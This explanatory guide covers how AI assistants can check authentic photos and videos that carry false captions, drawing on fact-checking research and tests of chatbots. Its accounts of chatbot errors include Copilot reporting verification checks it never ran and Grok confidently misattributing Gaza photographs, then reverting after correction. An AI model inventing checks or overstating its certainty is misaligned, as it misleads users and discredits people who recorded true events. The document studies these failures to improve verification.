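# How AI assistants should verify real photos and videos that carry a false caption

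## What it means for genuine footage to carry a false caption

Miscaptioned media are authentic photos or videos that someone presents with a false place, date, identity, event or cause. The false claim may appear in a caption, a headline, a voice-over or, often, text laid over the image. The fact-checking site Snopes has a separate rating, "Miscaptioned", for real photos and videos whose accompanying material "falsely describes their origin, context, and/or meaning". Research papers mostly call such material "out-of-context" media.

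Genuine footage can carry a false caption in several ways, as three invented examples show. A clip of a flooded underpass in Manila is posted as "Houston this morning". A photo of empty supermarket shelves from March 2020 is reposted in 2026 as proof of a new shortage. A video of a warehouse fire in Rotterdam is posted with the correct street and date, but the caption attributes the fire to a drone strike, while the fire service has traced it to a battery. Each post makes one or more caption claims, which are statements about the footage, such as its city, date or cause, that a checker can test separately. A user who pastes such a post into an AI assistant and asks "is this real?" is asking several questions, and the answers can differ.

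### Four questions inside "is this real?"

A useful way to pull the questions apart comes from Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, a collection of fact-checked claims for testing automated fact-checkers. They score claims on four properties, in a fixed order:

- **Media authenticity:** is the file a real recording, or did someone generate, alter or forge it?
- **Media contextualization:** does the post present the recording as what it is?
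- **Veracity:** is the accompanying statement true?
- **Context coverage:** does a true statement mislead because it leaves out something essential?

Suppose Houston really did flood that morning. In a fourth invented case, a photo of a nearly empty square has the caption "the crowd at Saturday's rally". A bystander took it in the right square on the right Saturday, but two hours before the rally began.

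| Property | "Houston" flood clip | Warehouse fire | Rally photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media authenticity | Authentic | Authentic | Authentic |
| Media contextualization | Wrong: this is Manila | Place and day are right | Place and day are right |
| Veracity | Houston did flood | False: no drone strike | Literally true |
| Context coverage | No further problem | Does not arise | Fails: the hour is missing |

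The flood clip is the easiest case to get wrong. The footage is authentic and the claim that Houston is flooded is true, but the footage is not evidence for that claim. An assistant that replies "fake" will leave the user thinking that Houston isn't flooded.

Each score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means there is not enough information. Scores below −1/3 count as negative decisions and those above 1/3 as positive. A negative decision on contextualization or veracity ends the assessment, because the claim has already failed. A negative decision on authenticity does not end it, and the overall score excludes authenticity, so a post that shows an AI-generated picture and openly describes it as one can still pass.

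The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp. Unaltered footage of a scene staged by actors counts as authentic under this scheme, but the post fails on context if it hides the staging. A screenshot of a fabricated image can also count as authentic, since it faithfully records what was on the screen. When Rothermel and colleagues compared their automated labels with human judgments, the two agreed on authenticity in 72.8% of 173 cases, against 91.3% for contextualization and 97.8% for veracity. Agreement was therefore lowest on authenticity, which users tend to ask about first. The wrong-cause case is also hard to classify, since "drone strike" could count as false context or as a false statement. Either label works if the answer identifies the stated cause as the error.

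Fact-checkers make a similar distinction. Logically Facts' *Fact check assessments*, the documentation for a fact-checking tool, describes one verdict for the media in a video and an independent verdict for the claims made in it.

### Why "is it AI?" does not settle the matter

A deepfake detector is a program that estimates from the pixels whether an image is synthetic or altered. Even a perfect detector would return "real" for the Manila clip under both the Houston caption and a correct one, so its result can't show whether a caption on authentic footage is true.

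In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of detection and provenance methods, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid signed record of a file's history, such as Content Credentials, can support the chain of custody but does not establish that the depicted event took place. They also hold that detection alone cannot establish source or factual truth.

Real detectors are also imperfect, especially on the copies that users tend to have. In one set of results that Jia and colleagues tabulate, a detector called DRCT scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on re-digitized images, which have been captured a second time. Another detector, DIRE, scored 79.4% overall but 1.4% on re-digitized images. Most of the listed detectors did worse on these images, though one older model, GramNet, did slightly better.

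Still, a weak signal might help if a system weighs it alongside other evidence. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, tested this directly. They compared three set-ups on pairs of images and text:

1. Five detectors that saw only the image (GRAMNet, BNext-M, NPR, FatFormer and ProDet).
2. A fact-checking system with no detector. A language model plans a series of tool calls, such as web searches and image analysis, and explores several lines of inquiry. Two further models then argue over the evidence, one as sceptic and one as supporter, and a third gives the verdict.
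3. The same fact-checking system with a detector's verdict and confidence added to the evidence, both during the search and during the debate.

The systems were tested on MMFakeBench, where most of the false items involve misleading text or repurposed images, and DGM4, which has more face swaps and edited faces. The main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching false items while keeping false alarms low. On MMFakeBench, the detectors alone scored between 0.25 and 0.53. The fact-checking system scored 0.81, and adding a detector lowered that to 0.74. On DGM4, the detectors scored between 0.33 and 0.49, the fact-checking system 0.55, and the combination 0.51.

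Sagar and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector's "real" label influencing the verdict on the claim. The detector confidently labels authentic photos with false captions "real", and the debating models then cite that label as evidence for the claim. On MMFakeBench, the combined system missed more false claims and wrongly rejected more true ones. In one failure case, the detector labelled a good face swap "real" with high confidence, the system cut its visual analysis short, and both debaters repeated the detector's result.

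The study covers only one fact-checking system and one way of feeding it the detector's output, with detectors from 2020 to 2024. Better detectors might well remove the face-swap failure, and in another of the published examples the detector helped by flagging a plainly synthetic picture. The DGM4 result is weak evidence about miscaptioned media, since so many of DGM4's images are manipulated. But the MMFakeBench result is consistent with the argument about the perfect detector, which still applies as detectors improve. An assistant should check for AI generation as one question among four, and it should never conclude that a caption is right because the file looks authentic.

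### How common miscaptioned media are

For years, few false posts used synthetic pictures, so an assistant could not have relied mainly on detecting them. For *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks, most of them from 2016 or later, and finished in November 2023. About 80% of the recent claims depended on an image, video or audio clip. The survey uses the term "context manipulation" for a false account of what an image shows, or of when or where it was taken. This was the most common type of image manipulation at every point with enough data. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023 and then rose quickly.

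The survey sorts false context by date, location, identity and circumstance. Circumstance covers cases such as a post that describes a celebration as a riot. About 40% of the context manipulations fitted none of the survey's narrower categories, which suggests that a checklist of "where, when, who" will miss many cases. In more than half of the context manipulations, the false caption was overlaid as text on the image itself. Anyone who reshares such an image also reshares the claim, and an assistant that reads only the typed message will miss it.

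In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel and colleagues extracted claims from roughly 400,000 published fact checks. Before any balancing of the data, the share of AI-generated media in those claims rose steadily and passed 25% by the last quarter of 2025, while the share of unaltered media fell. *AMMeBa*'s ranking is therefore too old to describe late 2026. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) still called out-of-context images the most prevalent form of multimodal misinformation. That may remain true, but the *VeriTaS* trend does not show whether it is, because the media that were not AI-generated include edited pictures as well as miscaptioned ones.

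Both sets of figures describe what fact-checkers chose to write about, which is different from what circulates. Dufour and colleagues found that early in 2023 several organizations often wrote up the same viral AI image, but this attention soon faded. Rothermel and colleagues had to drop about 105,000 reviews because they could not recover the original post. The figures show only that synthetic and miscaptioned media are both common enough that an assistant cannot assume either one.

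### The five facts a checker tries to recover

To show that a caption is wrong, it helps a great deal to know what is right. Journalists have a settled list for this. Urbani (2019), in *Verifying Online Information*, a guide that the journalism nonprofit First Draft published for reporters, sets out five "pillars":

- **Provenance:** is this the original piece of content, or a copy of something older?
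- **Source:** who captured it?
- **Date:** when?
- **Location:** where?
- **Motivation:** why did they make or publish it?

Urbani calls provenance the most important, and it is easy to see why. An older copy often brings the other four facts with it. (In this list the word has a narrow sense. More broadly, provenance means the whole route from the person who recorded the footage, through whoever first published it, to the user.)

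Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *Image, Tell me your story!*, traced the list to newsroom handbooks going back at least to 2013 and turned it into questions that a model can answer about an image. They then studied how fact-checkers use it, drawing on 1,676 images from the published work of Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan. The articles gave at least three of the five facts for 87% of the images. About 86% of the articles mentioned reverse image search, which takes an image and returns pages with the same or similar images. Only about 2% mentioned geolocation, which means finding a place from what is visible or audible. These figures probably make the method look more successful than it is, since fact-checkers publish the cases they solve and seldom write up searches that found nothing.

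One of their cases illustrates the five facts. A photo circulated as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia. The checkers found it on the Twitter account of the Addis Standard, a news outlet, in a post about a joint exercise of the US and Ethiopian armies. The dataset gives the source as the Addis Standard, the date as 16 August 2019, the location as the Hurso Training Center and the motive as showcasing the exercise. These facts are enough to refute the caption. But the date is that of the post, and the photo may have been taken earlier. An assistant should therefore say the photo was "online by 16 August 2019", because that is what the evidence supports.

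Two of the five facts, the source and the motive, are easy to attribute to the wrong person. The source is whoever recorded the footage, and the motive is that of whoever made or first published it. These people may have no connection to the account that spread the false caption. A photographer who covered an army exercise in good faith is not to blame for a caption a stranger adds two years later, and the stranger may have made an honest mistake.

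### Two ways to be wrong, and a third option

An assistant can accept a false caption and tell the user that the Manila clip shows Houston, or it can issue a false debunk, wrongly calling a correctly captioned photo or video old, fake or from somewhere else. False debunks get less attention but can do just as much harm. They discredit people who recorded something true, and in a flood or a war they may persuade someone to ignore a real warning.

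Published fact checks make false debunks easy to overlook. Fact-checkers concentrate on suspicious posts, so they rarely find a claim fully sound. Rothermel and colleagues put the share at about 0.3% of fact checks. A program that always answered "false" would therefore score very well on a raw sample of fact checks. But users also ask about ordinary, correctly captioned news footage, and the program would wrongly debunk all of it.

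Making an assistant more trusting or more suspicious of every caption only trades one kind of error for the other. The assistant should instead be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it says it is "about 80% sure", it should be right about 80% of the time, and "almost certainly Manila" should be wrong much less often than "probably Manila". It should also judge its confidence in each of a caption's claims separately, since a street sign may make the city nearly certain while leaving the year uncertain.

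Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence does not settle the question. Professionals do this routinely. HKBU Fact Check's *Verdicts and Explanations*, the rating guide of a university fact-checking desk in Hong Kong, includes "Unsubstantiated" for statements that the available evidence cannot verify, and the zero on the VeriTaS scale serves the same purpose. Urbani tells reporters to expect that some searches will end without a definitive answer, and to be open about what they know and what they don't. An assistant that always abstained would never issue a false debunk, but it would be useless. A good abstention still includes what the checks did establish.

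### What the assistant has in hand

How much an assistant can establish depends heavily on what information it receives. Jia and colleagues divide a piece of media into the visible or audible content, the records attached to it, and the context available to the checker. Two checkers can reach different conclusions about identical pixels because only one of them can see the history.

An original file may contain the photo or video along with some records, such as the date and coordinates that a camera writes into the file (EXIF data). Most social media platforms strip EXIF data from uploads, as Tonglet and colleagues note, so its absence proves nothing. A screenshot loses the original file's records and usually some sharpness, but it may preserve the caption, the account name and the displayed date. It can also preserve a post that its author has since corrected or deleted. Dufour and colleagues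 found that screenshots of social media posts were especially common among false image claims, and that some of those screenshots were fabricated. A link can lead to the post, its replies and a working timestamp, but if the assistant can't open it, the assistant has only the text of the link and no footage to examine.

With video, the system may also pass the model less than the user sent. In their tests, Rothermel and colleagues gave five evenly spaced frames from each clip to models that could not take video directly. A model given only these frames receives no speech or sirens, and may miss a road sign that is visible for only a second. It should tell the user about these gaps before commenting on the sound or the sequence of events.

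Search tools matter most. Without them, an assistant can read the signs in the picture, notice that the trees are bare although the caption is dated July, and perhaps recognize a famous photo from its training data. It cannot look for earlier copies, and it has little or no information about events after its training ended. It may be able to reject a caption that the picture plainly contradicts, but it will rarely have grounds to confirm one. With web search and reverse image search, it can look for an older post that gives the date and place, though such a post may exist even if the search finds nothing.

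## How assistants have answered when asked about real photos and videos

Many people ask AI assistants to check posts. On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post, tag the platform's assistant, Grok, and ask "is this true?" Grok usually answers publicly within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of replies containing similar phrases. About 90% of the answered requests were about whether a stated claim was true, and 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. A question about a miscaptioned photo could fall into either group, so these figures don't show how common such questions are.

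Grok's verdicts on posts in general look reasonable. Wack and Warren cite an earlier study in which Grok-3's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. Grok's sourcing looks worse. Only 30.4% of its answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link, and another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, which users can't check. Tracing a photo is harder than judging a written claim, and the journalists who have tested chatbots on it found many more mistakes.

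### Tracing ten news photographs

In the most detailed of these tests, from 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University chose ten photos of news events by professional photojournalists. All ten were authentic, and news outlets had published them widely. A fact-checker could have traced each one fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. The researchers gave the photos to seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking). They asked whether each photo was real, who took it, and where and when.

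An answer passed only if it correctly identified the photo's location, date and photographer. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center's account of the test in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that 14 of 280 answers (5%) passed. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers passing. If each chatbot answered the same number of queries, GPT-5 produced about 11 of the 14 passing answers, and the other six chatbots produced about three in total.

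The scoring was stricter than most users need. An answer failed if it named the wrong photographer, even if it gave the right city and day, which would be enough to check most captions. The chatbots were most accurate on location, less accurate on date and least accurate on the photographer, so the 5% figure understates how often they could have helped someone with a doubtful caption.

How the chatbots searched helps explain most of their errors. They seemed to describe the photo in words, search the web for that description, and refine the search as they went. Only GPT-5 seemed to occasionally run a reverse image search instead.

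Perplexity's Pro Search got all three facts right for only one of the ten photos, which showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. It picked out a number plate in the Spanish format, southern European stucco and stone trim, and muddy brown water. It then searched for floods that matched these details, found the right one, and looked for photographers who had covered it.

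Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues in the Valencia photo, but it also took the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt as a clue to the location. That left it with California or Italy, and because the other clues looked European, it answered that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy. A shirt is very weak evidence of where its wearer is, since people wear souvenir shirts everywhere. A chatbot that has identified the wrong city will also look for the date and photographer of the wrong flood.

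Searching by description can also fail because many photos fit the same words. One test photo showed a house in Azgour, Morocco, wrecked by the September 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high placed it in Ukraine, in the first weeks of the full-scale war with Russia. The description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both this photo and a news photo of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv. A closer look at the Moroccan photo might have revealed a difference, but the search terms included nothing to tell the two apart.

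Most of the chatbots recognized the Vatican in a photo of Pope Leo XIV from May 2025, but they mistook him for an earlier pope, usually Francis, and so got the date wrong as well. CJR suggests this happened because the training data held far more pictures of the earlier popes.

### Calling real photos AI-generated

Every chatbot in the Tow Center test labelled at least one of these ten authentic photos as AI-generated. The worst, o4-mini-high, mislabelled six. Chatbots also sometimes gave different answers for the downloaded file and a screenshot of the same photo, calling one AI-generated and the other real.

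GPT-5 made this kind of mistake with a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza. It answered that a thorough reverse search had not found the image at any reputable outlet or agency, and that the press would probably have covered such a striking scene. If someone really had searched the agencies' archives and found nothing, that would be some evidence. But the photo could be found, so the empty result showed only that the search was poor. An assistant that can't tell how well its search covered the likely places should report only that it found no earlier copy.

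Copilot's answer about a photo of the Myanmar earthquake was worse, because it described checks Copilot never ran. The answer listed EXIF data, although the upload was a screenshot and had none. It also listed reverse image searches on three services, a tool that estimates location from shadows, and a search of US copyright records. Copilot concluded that someone named "John Smith" had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Most readers would notice that Moscow was wrong, but if Copilot had named a more plausible city, the list of methods would have made the answer look unusually careful.

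When the researchers turned on longer-reasoning modes such as Deep Research, the chatbots declined to answer or expressed doubt less often, but they did not necessarily give more correct answers. In general, the chatbots' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they hedged some correct answers and stated some wrong ones flatly.

Most of the same chatbots could read blurred signs in a photo of a Los Angeles protest and work out exactly where the photographer had stood. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told CJR that chatbots' reasoning is often "just a first draft" and is useful when it gives a person a clue to verify.

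Newer models have since replaced all the ones in the test, so the result should not be quoted as a current error rate. GPT-5 already gave some reason for optimism in 2025, because it occasionally returned working links to pages that contained the photo, which suggests it had searched with the image itself. The Tow Center does not appear to have published a repeat of the test. The closest later tests measure other things. Bellingcat's retest with GPT-5 and Google's tools, carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, covers only identifying locations. The benchmark in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* began with 22 text questions.

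### False captions in Full Fact's 2026 trial

The Tow Center's photos were all real, and its test asked where they came from. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked about claims that its reporters had found to be false. Starting in February 2026, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask before publishing each fact check. The reporter put the question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and several Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), then asked it again after the article came out. The first round tests whether a chatbot can work out the answer from the available evidence, while in the second it may only need to find the article.

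In the first five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Many had nothing to do with miscaptioned footage. Sorting the published list by what each question was about gives these counts:

| Subject of the question | Errors before the fact check | Errors after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage or photos with a false caption | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Video-game or television scenes passed off as news | 2 | 0 | 2 |
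| AI-generated or edited images and videos | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Written claims and documents | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 33 | 6 | 39 |

A single entry can cover wrong answers from several chatbots. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked or how many answers were correct, so the 39 known failures can't be turned into an error rate.

In ten of the eleven miscaptioned cases from before publication, at least one chatbot gave what appears to be the false caption's story. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok described Spanish football fans as Albanians protesting against a land sale. Both chatbots and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a large fire in Belfast. Grok said a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia had happened in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks on Israel.

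The eleventh case involved a different error. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. A user would correctly doubt the caption, but would also believe that the fire never happened.

In three of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the false story that other chatbots gave but produced a different one. Grok answered that a circulating photo of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini answered that it showed the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. Gemini also misidentified a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a notorious parish council meeting from 2020, and a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a farmers' protest. An assistant can reject a caption without offering a replacement, and in these cases "I can't tell what this shows" would have been more accurate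 than the specific answers Gemini gave.

The chatbots did much better in the second round, after publication. Only two of the eleven miscaptioned items appear again among the errors, and in some cases the chatbots cited Full Fact's own articles. Both errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still called the market fire AI-generated and still confused two "Unite the Kingdom" marches.

### How far the companies' objections go

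OpenAI and Google both objected to the method, while X did not respond. OpenAI's first objection was that Full Fact had used the API, which software developers use to access a model, and so had not tested ChatGPT as most people use it. Google made the same complaint about Gemini and added that the models were out of date. It also retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the site "consistently debunked" them.

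The point about the API is fair, since a consumer app can have search tools and instructions that a plain API call lacks, but it probably doesn't explain everything. Grok and at least one Gemini model used the new fact checks in their second answers, so at least some of the systems could apparently access the web.

The complaint about the models' age is weaker. Full Fact described Gemini 3 as Google's most recent generation when it published the trial in August 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared in five of the eleven first-round errors on miscaptioned media, compared with six for 2.5 Pro and four for 2.5 Flash. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they give no reason to think that only the older ones made errors.

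Google's retest doesn't show how well a chatbot can check a video on the day it spreads, because the company ran the test after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks were already online. Finding a published debunk is useful, but Full Fact's second round had already shown that chatbots are much better at that than at checking a new video.

The prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which was OpenAI's other objection and the most important one. Some answers read as though the chatbot had never opened the link. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". The trial therefore reveals little about how well these models interpret images, but it is still good evidence that they sometimes answer without opening the link. Many users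 paste links too, and an assistant that can't open one should say so and ask for the file.

Despite these objections, the trial shows that the errors happened, but it is very little evidence of how often someone using a current app would encounter one.

Results from other tests in the same period are mixed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Those questions concerned narratives, and existing coverage may have helped with the answers, though it does not guarantee a correct one. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (Full Fact, 2025) describes searches with stills from misleading videos that the charity had already checked.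 For at least ten of the clips, Google's AI summary failed to recognize the problem. In one example in The Independent, the summary placed a still that appears to show a crowded beach in Goa, India, on "Dover Beach", in line with a viral caption about asylum seekers arriving in England.

Assistants can also disagree about the same picture. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photo from a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. This disagreement shows why a user shouldn't treat any one reply as settled, though one photo isn't enough to show which assistant is best.

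### The Gaza photographs

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Aymeric Caron, a member of the French parliament, posted it the next day. When X users asked Grok about the picture, it wrongly answered that the girl was Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and that the photo dated from October 2018. Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025) adds that Grok also wrongly credited the picture to Tyler Hicks of the New York Times.

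This is a false debunk, and it harmed Caron as well as the girl. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes how the answer spread and how Caron was accused of peddling disinformation after posting a genuine and recent photo. When users challenged the answer, Grok replied that it relied on "verified sources". It eventually acknowledged the error, but the next day it again placed the photo in Yemen.

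Grok had already made the same kind of mistake several times that summer. In late July it answered that a photo of a girl begging for food in a Gaza crowd showed a girl from Iraq's Yazidi religious minority fleeing the Islamic State in 2014. Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP) had taken the photo in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. DW's *Fact check* (2025) used a Google reverse image search to trace it to a set of 11 AP photos, and found another AP picture of the girl from a different angle. Users were citing Grok's answer as proof that people were using old pictures from elsewhere to exaggerate the hunger in Gaza.

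US Senator Bernie Sanders posted two photos of a malnourished child, and a user asked Grok what year they were from, without questioning the place. Grok answered that they came from a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016, and did not show Gaza. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, found them in AP's library, where they are recorded as taken by Jehad Alshrafi in the Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025. The French newspaper *Libération* was accused of manipulation after Grok gave the same false origin for a photo by al-Qattaa.

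The details in Grok's answers made them persuasive. In one answer about the girl in the crowd, it named a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said, and the date 11 August 2014. In another it gave 10 August. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) quotes a third answer, which cited "multiple fact-checks" and said the account's supposed misattribution fitted propaganda tactics, although the account had captioned the photo correctly. On 28 July, after users objected, Grok gave the right photographer and date and said that no 2014 match existed. The next day it called the Yazidi story "confirmed".

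No outsider knows exactly why this happened. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that he suspected Grok's standing instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Those instructions could have led Grok to distrust press photos, but Berry was only guessing, and his explanation fits poorly with one of AFP's own checks. The agency showed the picture of Mariam Dawwas to Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, and Le Chat also placed it in Yemen, although its training data included AFP articles.

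It seems at least as likely that the assistant confused similar pictures. Dirga found real Reuters photos of Yazidi refugees from 2014, including one of a girl of similar age and features, but none matched the Gaza photo. A system that looks for "a distressed girl in a crowd" could easily mix them up, much as o4-mini-high mixed up the two damaged kitchens. Whatever the cause, comparing the supposed original with the Gaza photo side by side would have exposed the error.

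Later cases also involved video. In December 2025 a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Grok described the clip as an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* records that the answer also cited searches showing "no verified location". A search might find no verified location for footage of an attack that has only just happened, and that is no reason to call the clip old. According to AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*, X users attached a note to Grok's reply to confirm that the video was real.

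None of this gives a rate for false debunks. Full Fact's trial started from false claims, so it could hardly measure them, and the Gaza cases are known because they caused a scandal. But assistants have many opportunities to make such errors. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of posts to be true, among those on which it gave a true or false verdict. That figure relies on Grok's own judgment, but they also had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. Where Perplexity could assess the verdicts, it agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. If Grok's share is roughly right, a user who asks "is this true?" is about as likely to be asking about an accurate post as a false one.

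Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told Orsini and Mahieddine that people should never use chatbots to verify facts. The cases support a narrower rule that nobody should accept a chatbot's account of where a photo came from unless the chatbot links to a page showing the same photo, with a date and a credit that the reader can check.

### Signs of a bad answer

Some of these failures are visible in the answer, but others appear only when someone compares the answer with the source, asks the question again, or reads the log of the assistant's searches and tool calls, which developers can usually see.

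| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Repeating the false caption | The answer gives the caption's place and event but offers no independent evidence for them |
| Confusing two similar pictures | The answer names an "original", but the link is missing or leads to a different picture |
| Relying on one weak clue | The location depends on something portable, such as a shirt, while other clues point elsewhere |
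| Treating an empty search as proof | "No match found" leads straight to "AI-generated" or "old footage" |
| Inventing checks | The answer reports a check that was impossible, such as reading EXIF data from a file that has none, or the log contains no matching tool call |
| Replacing one false story with another | The answer rejects the caption and gives a precise new event without a source |
| Describing footage it never opened | The description doesn't fit the picture, or the log shows that the link failed to load |
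| Losing a correction | The same question gets the old wrong answer again in a new conversation |

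## Working out what the caption claims and what the footage shows

Two of these failures, repeating the false caption and relying on one weak clue, can begin before the assistant has searched for anything. The assistant should therefore start by making two lists, one of what the caption claims and one of what can be seen and heard in the footage.

### Splitting the caption into claims

In an invented post from 12 November 2026, a 20-second video shows police facing a crowd in a street at night. The caption reads, "Police tear-gas striking nurses outside the health ministry in Lisbon last night, after the minister cut their pay." It makes at least five claims.

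| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Would an error change the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: police fired tear gas at the crowd | A longer clip shows officers firing canisters | A longer clip shows a protester lighting a smoke flare | Yes |
| People: the crowd were striking nurses | A nurses' union called its members to that spot, and its name is on the banners | A news agency's caption identifies them as dockworkers | Yes |
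| Place: outside the health ministry in Lisbon | The building and street match the ministry | The street matches one in another city | Yes for another city, hardly for the next street |
| Date: the evening of 11 November 2026 | Several people posted their own recordings of the scene that night | A copy of the clip was online a year earlier | Yes for another year, hardly for the day before |
| Cause (implied): a pay cut led to the protest | The government published the cut, and the union cites it | The union gives a different reason | Yes, because the post blames the minister |

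The assistant can fill in the last column by swapping each detail for a plausible alternative and asking whether a reader would still draw the same conclusion. This shows which claims deserve the most checking and keeps the assistant from calling a caption false over a trivial error, such as a date that is off by one day.

Researchers have written rules for splitting sentences into claims for automated checking, and these rules mostly also work for captions. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), which tests whether images support statements, tells its model to use only information in the statement, without adding places or causes, and to produce as few claims as possible. Its rule of keeping an event's subject, verb, object and location together suits captions badly, because a caption on genuine footage is often wrong only about the location.

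The assistant should not add causes to the caption's claims, but it should record a cause that the caption implies. The invented caption says only that the police acted "after" the pay cut, yet most readers will take the cut as the reason for the protest. If the assistant records that cause as implied, it can later call the caption misleading without accusing the poster of having stated it.

Reported speech contains two claims, that someone said something and that what they said is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said. If the caption had read "the union says 40 nurses were hurt", finding the union's statement would confirm only the first claim, and the number of injuries would still need checking.

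An assistant needs the date of a post to interpret a relative date in its caption. In the invented example, "last night" means 11 November, but if another account copies the same words on 3 December, it means 2 December. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a competition for systems that check such posts, supplies metadata such as the claim's date and location. An assistant that has only a cropped screenshot may have to ask for the date. The competition also treats causal and numerical claims as separate types, and its list of checking methods includes written evidence and consultation as well as image analysis. Image analysis would not be enough in the invented example, because nothing in a street video could establish the pay cut.

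Some or all of the claims may be outside the typed caption, in overlaid text, the voice-over or hashtags. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a study of misleading image posts on X, gives an example in which the typed text is only "Are you awake yet?" and the picture contains a written argument about melting icebergs. Finally, the assistant can check for omissions using the list in *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset. The list covers the people, things, event, date, location, motivation and source of an image.

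### Describing the footage without the caption

The assistant should then describe the footage as if it had no caption, and keep its observations separate from its inferences. If the officers' vests in the invented clip read "POLICIA", that wording is an observation. "This is Portugal" would be a poor inference from it, because without an accent mark the word could be Spanish, Portuguese or Catalan. If the crowd is chanting in Spanish, Lisbon becomes less likely, though Spanish speakers also protest in Portugal. A speaker's accent might narrow the region further, but the assistant should label it as a weak clue.

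Clothing, smoke and weather can also be ambiguous. People in white tunics may be health workers or cooks. Drifting white smoke could come from tear gas, a flare or a fire extinguisher. A wet road doesn't prove that it rained, but it may still be useful when someone compares the clip with weather records. Markings on a police van identify the force better than its colour does, because many forces use similar colours.

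With video, the description should also note every cut and overlay. If the clip jumps after eight seconds from a wide view of the crowd to a close-up of a canister, the two shots may come from different nights. An overlaid "LISBON" is part of the claim, so it isn't independent evidence of where the video was filmed. Overlaid text usually stays in place on the screen as the camera moves, while a real street sign moves with the scene.

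An assistant should describe unreadable text as "illegible" and include any letters that are clear. Models often guess instead. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels that couldn't be inferred from the rest of a scientific chart. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of these cases, for example reading a blurred "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support". Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of them, although the two models described intact charts about equally well. A similar guess at a shop name in a street photo could send a search to the wrong city, though these results come from charts.

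Text in an image is sometimes legible in the file but not in the version the model receives. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, explains that the system shrinks large images first. On recent models, a frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels becomes 2576 by 1449. Cropping the original around a sign may therefore make the sign readable. The guide also warns against cropping out important context, so the assistant should describe the whole frame before examining the details.

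### Why the caption should wait

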